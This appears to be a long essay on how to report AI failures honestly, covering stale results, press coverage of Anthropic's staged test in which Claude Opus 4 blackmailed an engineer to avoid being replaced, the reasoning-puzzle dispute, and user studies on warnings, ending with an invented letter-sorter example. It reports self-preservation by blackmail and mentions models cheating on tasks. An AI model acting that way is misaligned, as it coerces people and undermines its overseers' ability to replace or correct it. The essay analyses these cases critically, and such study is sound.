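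The shortfall from a perfect score on the altered passages fell by about half in two years. Bowman concludes that there is no reason to expect current models to fail in a similar way or to a similar degree. He is right about the degree, but the table doesn't support his claim about the way they fail. XLNet-Base still scored 12 to 20 points lower on altered passages than on ordinary ones, so the failure mode persisted in a weaker form. In 2020, a writer could fairly have cited the 2017 paper for discovering the problem, but needed newer results to show how serious it still was.

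Even new papers often describe old models, because careful analysis takes time. Bowman took a random sample of ten papers that analysed pretrained language models at NAACL 2021, a major conference on language technology. None studied a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT, which came out in 2018. The median lag between a model's release and the analysis was nearly three years. A similar check of a conference later in 2021 found a lag of two years. Ten papers are a small sample, but a lag of two or three years matters because later models can do much better. On one test of commonsense reasoning, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, a later model of similar design, scored 96%.

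This lag can distort a literature review even if every paper in it is accurate. The review will set the successes of the newest models beside the weaknesses of models from several years earlier, and the weaknesses may look so severe that readers doubt the successes.

Bowman proposes that anyone describing a failure should state what kind of model failed and whether it is significantly less capable than the current best. He asks for less detail about successes because developers try to preserve successes and remove failures in the next model. An old success is therefore usually better evidence about a new model than an old failure is. The exceptions are the negative flips described earlier, in which an update breaks something that used to work.

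A result also stays relevant for as long as people use the model it describes. The 2021 study of failures in the first version of Epic's sepsis model still applied to organisations that kept that version after the second came out.

### A staged blackmail test in the press

Anthropic reported a blackmail test in its system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025. Testers asked the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for replacing it was having an affair. They also instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

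The model attempted blackmail in 84% of runs in which the emails described its replacement as more capable but sharing its values, and more often when the replacement seemed to have different values. Anthropic designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. When other options were available, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. The system card calls such extreme actions "rare and difficult to elicit" and says they don't appear to reflect a tendency in ordinary contexts.

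Press accounts differed in how soon they told readers about these conditions:

- Shibu (2025), in *New AI Model Will Likely Blackmail You If You Try to Shut It Down*, turned the result into a prediction about ordinary use. A line under the headline does mention that the model had to choose between blackmail and deactivation.
- Fox Business' *AI system resorts to blackmail when its developers try to replace it* opens with the claim that the model can blackmail developers and "isn’t afraid to use it". The design of the test comes further down.
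- BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* leaves the test out of its headline but mentions it in the first sentence, and later gives the forced choice and Anthropic's other caveats.
- PC Gamer put the 84% in its headline and told readers in the text that the figure needed context.
- Fortune (2025) called the test fictional in its opening sentence.

Most of these articles contain the facts a careful reader needs. The misleading part is usually the headline or the opening, which is all that many people see.

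The model attempted blackmail in 84% of runs of one scenario, but a user wants to know how often it would do so in real work. To work that out, Anthropic would have needed to know how often such a scenario arises. If it arose in one session in a million and the model behaved as it did in the test, the model would attempt this kind of blackmail 0.84 times per million sessions.

The system card's summary describes the extreme actions as rare, while the detailed section reports that the model "will often attempt to blackmail the engineer". Both can be true, since the behaviour was rare across the situations Anthropic tried and common in this one. But Anthropic doesn't report how many scenarios it tried before finding one that led to blackmail this often, so readers can't tell how rare the behaviour was.

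*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) criticises both the research on AI scheming and the way people describe it. It compares claims that AI systems scheme against their developers with earlier claims that apes had learned language. It calls for fewer anecdotes, proper control conditions and less language that attributes mental states to models without good reason. "Isn't afraid" is an example of such language. A control for the blackmail test could keep the emails about the affair but remove the threat to replace the model. If the model still threatened the engineer, self-preservation would be a poor explanation.

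The result still matters even though the scenario was artificial, because it shows that the model's training had not removed the behaviour. In a follow-up study of models from several companies, Anthropic said it knew of no case in real use, but presented its tests as an early warning. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, quotes Anthropic's admission that the prompts may have had a "Chekhov's gun" effect, in which the model used the affair because the story seemed to call for it. But he also quotes a finding that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far more often when it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was real than when it wrote that it was in a test. This weakens the idea that the model was only playing along. However, Anthropic did not assign these beliefs at random, so something else in those runs may have affected both what the model wrote and what it did.

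In 2026, Anthropic gave two conditions for applying a staged result to real use: a similar situation could plausibly arise, and the model would behave there as it did in the test. The blackmail test provides little evidence on either. It is also out of date as a description of Anthropic's models. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that the later Claude Haiku 4.5 did not attempt blackmail in any scenario in Anthropic's evaluation.

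### Inability or a poor test of ability

A model can fail a test because it lacks an ability or because the test was a poor way to look for it. *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper by researchers at Apple, started a widely followed dispute about this in June 2025. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, on puzzles that can be made harder in steps. In the Tower of Hanoi, for instance, a model has to list every move needed to transfer a stack of disks from one peg to another without placing a larger disk on a smaller one.

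The models solved small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to about zero on larger ones. As the puzzles approached that size, the models also began to write out less of their reasoning, although they were well below their output limits. Shojaee and colleagues interpreted this as a fundamental limit on the models' reasoning.

Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed the language model Claude Opus as an author. He later said he had meant the paper as a joke and that it contained mistakes, but its main objections are worth checking separately.

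One explanation for the failures was that the answers were too long for the models to write. A Tower of Hanoi puzzle with *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 15 disks take 32,767. At about ten tokens (pieces of words) per move, that is over 300,000 tokens, and the models could write only 64,000 or so. This explains failures on the largest puzzles, but models were already failing at ten disks, which take 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens.

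Another objection was that some of the puzzles had no solution. In the river-crossing puzzle, six or more pairs of people can't get across in a boat that holds three without breaking the rules, so the test marked every answer as a failure. This makes the results from the unsolvable puzzles worthless as evidence about reasoning. OpenAI found the same kind of flaw in the programming benchmarks.

The reply also reported that models did well when asked for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks. That helps anyone who needs the moves, but it is weaker evidence of reasoning because this program appears in many textbooks.

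In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated two of the puzzles with changes. They had models solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, which removed the length problem, but the models still struggled at around eight disks. Models succeeded on river crossings with more than 100 pairs when the puzzles had a solution, but these puzzles are easier than their size suggests. With so many pairs, the puzzle is solvable only if the boat holds at least four people, and then it can always be solved by repeatedly sending two pairs across and bringing one pair back.

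The scoring may have made the failure look more sudden than it was, because one wrong move makes the whole answer wrong. Suppose a model gets each move right 99.8% of the time, whatever the size of the puzzle:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 94% |
| 7 | 127 | 78% |
| 8 | 255 | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 13% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 0.03% |

This model is equally reliable on every move, even though a graph of the last column would look like a collapse in reasoning. The limitation would still matter to anyone who needs a long list without mistakes. The accurate description would be "makes about two mistakes per 1,000 moves". From that, readers could also see what to do about it, such as checking each move with a program.

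The dispute supports a narrower claim than either side's title, namely that early-2025 models without tools were unreliable at carrying out long procedures exactly. To check whether a failure reflects inability, a tester can change one feature of the test at a time, such as the answer format or the length limit, and see whether performance recovers.

Some claims of inability come from arguments rather than tests. In 2020, Bender and Koller argued that a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning, which they defined as how language relates to the world outside it. Under that definition, even a program that translated perfectly might have no access to meaning. Bowman considers the argument sound under some definitions of meaning, but found later papers that cite it as if it were a finding about how well models perform.

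### Whether underclaiming or overclaiming does more harm

Bowman argues that underclaiming, or playing down what AI systems can do, can undermine the warnings it is meant to strengthen. Suppose researchers warn a company that its program for screening job applicants is biased. To persuade the company to stop using it, they add that such programs don't understand language. The company can see that the program does what the company wants, so it stops trusting the researchers and ignores their accurate warning about bias. Bowman also argues that governments and companies will prepare badly for more powerful systems if experts play down what the current ones can do.

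A critic could reply that overclaiming is more common and does more damage. Developers profit from exaggerating what their systems can do, and have large budgets for publicity. Hospitals had widely adopted Epic's sepsis model before researchers in Michigan found it much less accurate than Epic had reported. Such a mistake can harm patients, whereas an overly negative sentence in a research paper may affect nobody. Bowman accepts that hype is a serious problem that can lead to reckless use of AI, and that it is probably worst in company publicity and the media.

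There is little good evidence on how often papers underclaim or overclaim. Bowman collected examples of underclaiming but did not estimate what share of papers do it. The examples of overclaiming don't show how common it is either, because researchers tend to re-examine claims that already look doubtful. The audit of SWE-bench Pro allows a narrow comparison, since engineers checked the same tasks for flaws that make models look better and flaws that make them look worse. In about 28% of the tasks they judged to be broken, the main flaw was a test weak enough to pass incomplete work. Most of the others had flaws that would make good models look worse. But this count leaves out memorised and copied solutions, which make models look better. Outside benchmarks, overclaiming is probably more common, given developers' incentives.

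Which figure is more dangerous to rely on depends on the decision. A company that wants to leave GPT-5.6 Sol alone with a two-week task would be taking a serious risk if it relied on the 270-hour figure, which counts cheating as success. For a government estimating what criminals could do with the model, the 11.3-hour figure could be more dangerous, since criminals may not care whether the model breaks rules to reach its goal.

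Bowman's claim about lost trust is plausible, but he supports it with reasoning, not an experiment. It also doesn't apply to every misleading failure report. The blackmail headlines made a model seem more dangerous than the test had shown, and Fortune (2025) asked whether the backlash would discourage other companies from being as open as Anthropic. If it does, the public will hear about fewer failures, even though the models will have just as many.

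Even if overclaiming is the bigger problem, underclaiming doesn't correct it. A hospital that reads both an inflated accuracy figure and an exaggerated account of failures still can't tell how accurate the system is, because it doesn't know how far off either one is. The critic's best remaining point is that strict standards could discourage failure reports from outsiders, who have much less money than developers. That is a good reason not to require outsiders to repeat every test on the newest model. But Bowman's rule requires only a description of the model and the test, which takes a sentence or two.

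## What readers take from a failure report, and how to write one

An accurate failure report is useful only if its readers make better decisions afterwards. Ideally, they rely on the system less where it fails and just as much everywhere else. Researchers have tested whether people can learn to do this from experience, and whether telling them where the system fails helps.

### Learning from experience where a system fails

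Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy* (not the CheckList paper with the same main title), used a game in which workers inspected objects on an assembly line with advice from a simulated AI called Marvin. For each object, a worker could accept Marvin's judgment or press a button to get the right answer for no pay. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, and accepting wrong advice cost 16. Marvin failed on a particular kind of object, such as small circles, and workers had to learn which kind from their results. Each version of the game had 25 workers.

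The workers gradually learned simple patterns in Marvin's failures. They earned more when one description covered all the failures than when it took two, and less when the objects had more features. Inconsistent errors were much harder to learn. When Marvin was wrong on 85% of the objects that fit the pattern and 15% of the rest, the share of workers making the best choice stayed close to 50%.

That version also gave workers little reason to trust Marvin, since accepting its advice on objects outside the pattern earned only 1 cent on average. On the other hand, Bansal and colleagues discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove people who weren't trying. This probably also removed some who tried and failed to learn, so the results may make learning look easier than it is.

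Most real systems make mistakes both inside and outside their weak areas. In the letter-sorting office, the classifier misfiles 40% of handwritten letters and 5% of typed ones, but typed letters are so common that they account for 475 of its 675 mistakes. A clerk who looked only at the mistakes might wrongly conclude that the classifier was worse at sorting typed letters.

People who understand a failure pattern can do more than ignore the system's advice. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a combat game with AIs that researchers had altered to fail in specific situations, such as when an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Players who understood the pattern made better choices about when to use the AI. They could also position their own units to lure enemies out of that corner. (Some of their advantage may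 have come from skill, since better players may also be quicker to spot a pattern.)

People may continue to follow a language model's bad advice. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), a consistently unhelpful model still persuaded participants 61% of the time when they were unsure of their own answers. The figure fell to 21%, not significantly above chance, only when participants were very confident and had received feedback showing that the model was unhelpful. The experiments did not test written warnings, so a good one might also work. Because the model was unhelpful throughout, the experiments also don't show whether people can learn to distrust a model on only one kind of question.

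### Telling people where a system fails

In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) had 225 online participants each do one of three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, labelling satellite images or identifying birds. Some worked alone and some had advice from an AI. The rest had the same advice plus a description, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance", whenever an item was of a type the AI handled badly.

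The study simulated the AI so that every participant saw the same number of errors. Each participant saw 30 items. Twenty were ordinary, and the AI was right on 95% of them. The other ten came from two weak subgroups, where it was right 40% and 20% of the time.

| Task | Overall gain from AI with descriptions over no AI (95% interval) | Overall gain over AI alone | Gain over AI alone on weak subgroups |
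|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | 6 to 22 points | Not significant | Not significant |
| Satellite images | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |
| Birds | 0 to 16 points | Not significant | Significant for one of two |

Cabrera and colleagues conclude that descriptions can significantly improve decisions made with AI. But isolating the effect of the descriptions requires comparing people who saw them with people who had the AI alone, and overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between those groups on any task. With about 25 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

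The description helped most clearly with two similar species of woodpecker. People who had only the AI did worse on these birds than people with no AI, presumably because they followed its mistakes. Those who also saw the description avoided this loss.

The descriptions did not seem to make people rely less on the AI where it was reliable. On the ordinary items, participants who saw descriptions did better in all three tasks than those working without the AI, and their trust ratings did not differ significantly from those of participants who had the AI without descriptions. However, the study showed people correcting the AI's failures in only one of the six subgroups where it was weak.

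In the fake-review task, one reason may be that people working alone were right only 56% of the time, so their own judgment was little help even when they knew the AI was probably wrong. Because a review is either real or fake, they could have been right 80% of the time on the worst subgroup by choosing the opposite of the AI's answer. But the description gave only the AI's accuracy, and participants had to work out for themselves how to use it.

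These conditions were also favourable for a warning, because it appeared beside the item it applied to and a third of the items needed one. A limitation that someone read in a document weeks earlier would probably have less effect.

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested a warning given in advance. They showed 418 people in the UK 15 predictions from a model that judges whether a skin lesion is a melanoma. One group saw no example predictions beforehand. Another saw one confident and one unconfident example. A third saw the same kinds of example along with a warning that slight rotation, blurring or changes in brightness could greatly alter the model's output. (Two more groups saw only confident or only unconfident examples.)

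Participants then rated how much they trusted each prediction and how accurate they thought it was. The warned group's ratings differed from those of the group with no examples, but the differences were small and inconsistent. The warned group's ratings did not differ significantly from those of the group that saw both kinds of example without the warning, so the warning itself may have had no effect.

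It also gave participants no reason to doubt one prediction more than another, because they couldn't tell from a photograph whether a slight blur had changed the prediction. A warning about a recognisable type of lesion might have worked better.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw influenced them more than the introductions they had read beforehand. Their analysis probably exaggerates the difference. They mainly looked at the gap between a person's ratings and the model's measured performance, usually on the cases that person saw. For trust, the set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in this gap, and the introductions explained about 3%. But the gap would have varied between sets of cases even if everyone had given identical ratings, because the model did better on some sets than on others. For the trust ratings themselves, the figures were much closer, at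 6.4% for the cases and 5.4% for the introductions.

Researchers have also tried putting warnings within a language model's answer, such as highlighting uncertain passages or adding phrases that express doubt. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that only some kinds of uncertainty information help people rely on a model appropriately.

### What people understand from documentation

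Readers first have to understand the document that describes a limitation. For *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues interviewed 20 analysts who used machine learning at work but had no formal training in it. They gave each one a Hugging Face model card for a model that labels text as positive or negative. Almost half could not correctly explain what the model did.

The list of unintended uses was also unclear. One analyst asked, "how would I know what [is] unintended?" Another expected to lose patience after searching for information for 30 or 40 seconds. In separate interviews, one of the ten experts thought the model did well on a subgroup, then changed their mind after seeing how few examples the subgroup contained.

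Nearly all the analysts in Crisan and colleagues' study found an interactive card easier to understand than the card they saw first. The interactive card had a plain summary and let them try their own sentences. But they always saw it second, after a demonstration, which may explain some of the preference. The researchers also did not measure whether either card led to better decisions.

In *fAIlureNotes*, Moore, Liao and Subramonyam (2023) asked ten designers and product managers to examine a model that finds objects in photographs, for use in a language-learning app. Each participant used both Hugging Face's interactive model card and a new tool that compares the model's output with what the designer expected and labels the type of failure. All ten wrote down ideas for handling failures while using the tool, but none did while using the card, although five talked about failure patterns.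 The tool had an advantage in this comparison because it provided a space for such notes and suggested remedies.

The study also shows how easily people can misdiagnose a failure. The model had no category for two thirds of the objects that participants labelled. One designer, using the card, wondered whether a reflection had stopped the model from recognising a cooking pot. He later realised that the tool would probably have shown him that the model had no such category. A developer could prevent this confusion by publishing a list of the objects the model can recognise.

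### What an entry should contain

The experiments most strongly support stating a simple context and what to do in it. Cabrera and colleagues recommend that descriptions be actionable, simple and limited to failures that are common or serious. The description "handwritten letters" is simple enough to remember. "Handwritten letters from businesses, or typed ones with a table on the second page" might fit the errors better, but the results with Marvin suggest people would find it harder to apply.

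The entry should also name a baseline and give the system's and the baseline's scores on the same cases. In the bird task, people who doubted the AI could rely on their own knowledge, but in the review task they had no good alternative. A reader who sees only the system's score can't tell which situation they are in.

An interval and the number of cases help readers avoid the mistake the expert made with the small subgroup. The entry also needs to include how the tester found the failure and how many other conditions they examined, because the worst of many subgroups can look weak by chance. None of these experiments tested whether readers use that information correctly, so a developer should correct the result for the number of conditions examined and publish the details so that others can check.

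The version and date matter because users form expectations about where a system is reliable. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) argues that updates should remain compatible with those expectations, which the negative flips described earlier violate. The system Reuel and colleagues describe has a field for whether a model is still maintained or has a successor, which would help readers judge whether an entry still applies.

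People start to ignore warnings if they see too many, so a developer can use severity and expected frequency to decide which failures to put first. A failure's expected frequency is the share of uses in which its context arises, multiplied by the failure rate in that context. Users with a different mix of cases can replace that share with their own.

### The paired comparison

Two accuracy scores don't show how often the programs fail on the same letters. The full results for the 500 handwritten letters do:

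| | Rule right | Rule wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier right | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Classifier wrong | 110 | 90 | 200 |
| Total | 350 | 150 | 500 |

Letters that both programs sorted correctly, or both misfiled, favour neither. The difference in accuracy therefore comes entirely from the 170 letters that only one program got right:

difference = (60 − 110) / 500 = −10 percentage points

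Its standard error, a measure of how much the difference would vary between samples, is

√(60 + 110 − (60 − 110)²/500) / 500 = √165 / 500 ≈ 2.57 percentage points

The 95% interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which gives about −15 to −5 points. If the programs had sorted separate samples of 500 letters and got the same scores, the interval would be about −16 to −4. Using the same letters makes the interval slightly narrower here because the programs' mistakes overlap a little more than they would by chance.

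The table also suggests a better procedure than using either program alone. A clerk could read the letters for which the two programs choose different departments, since at least one program must be wrong about each. There would be between 170 and 260 of these letters, depending on how often the programs chose different wrong departments. If the clerk made no mistakes, at most 90 of the 500 letters would still go to the wrong department, compared with 150 under the rule alone. Readers couldn't calculate these figures from the two accuracy scores.

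### The entry for the letter sorter

The entry should begin with a short summary for readers who will spend only a few seconds on it:

We recommend the keyword rule for handwritten letters and the classifier for typed ones. In our September 2026 test, the rule sorted 70% of handwritten letters correctly, compared with 60% for the classifier.

The details can follow in a table. (Those that don't come from the earlier example are also invented.)

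| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Context | Handwritten letters, which clerks can recognise on opening the envelope |
| Baseline | The office's keyword rule |
| Scores on handwritten letters | Classifier 300 of 500 (60%), rule 350 of 500 (70%) |
| Difference | Classifier 10 points lower, 95% interval 5 to 15 points lower |
| Scores on all letters | Classifier 93.25%, rule 87.1% |
| How we found the problem | We compared both programs on mail from June, then tested handwriting again on new mail. All scores above come from the new mail. |
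| Extent of the search | 12 kinds of letter. The rule did better only on handwriting. |
| Version and date | Classifier 3.1 and the August 2026 keyword list, tested in September 2026 |
| Severity | A misfiled letter usually arrives two days late. The classifier misfiled six urgent handwritten letters and the rule five, too few to show a difference. |
| Expected frequency | If 5% of letters are handwritten, the classifier misfiles about 20 handwritten letters in every 1,000 letters of all kinds. The rule misfiles about 15. |
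| What to do | Give handwritten letters to the rule. If a clerk has time, run both programs on them and read the letters on which they disagree. |

The interval needs no correction for the 12 kinds the office examined, because the office confirmed the problem on new letters. If it had used the same 500 letters to both find and confirm the problem, a Bonferroni correction would widen the interval to about 3 to 17 points.

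The branch office where 60% of the mail is handwritten can use the same entry. If the classifier and the rule are as accurate on handwriting there as at the head office, then out of every 1,000 letters, the classifier would misfile about 240 handwritten ones and the rule about 180.

### A vague version and an alarming version

The office could report the same result in two other ways, both of them true:

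- **Vague:** "Performance may be reduced on some handwritten documents."
- **Alarming:** "AI letter sorter misfiles 200 handwritten letters and loses to a simple list of keywords."

A clerk reading the vague version can't tell whether the classifier loses one point of accuracy on handwriting or 30. That version doesn't mention the rule, so the clerk has no reason to think anything else would do better. "Some" also suggests that only certain handwritten letters cause trouble, without indicating which. Most clerks would probably keep using the classifier for everything.

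The alarming version gives the number of mistakes but not the number of letters tested, and it leaves out the typed letters, on which the classifier does much better than a list of keywords. A manager who reads it may believe that the classifier is worse overall and replace it.

| Version | Likely response | Misfiled letters out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | Use the classifier for everything | 675 |
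| Alarming | Use the rule for everything | 1,290 |
| Full entry | Use the rule for handwritten letters only | 625 |

In this example, the alarming version does far more damage than the vague one because it leads the office to give up a system that works well on 95% of its mail. At the branch office, where the rule does better overall, the vague version would do more damage.

The responses in the table are guesses, but the office could test them with a simple experiment. It could give each version to a randomly chosen third of its clerks, show them a mixture of typed and handwritten letters, and ask which program they would use for each letter. If the full entry works, clerks who read it will choose the rule more often for handwritten letters than other clerks do, but no more often for typed ones.
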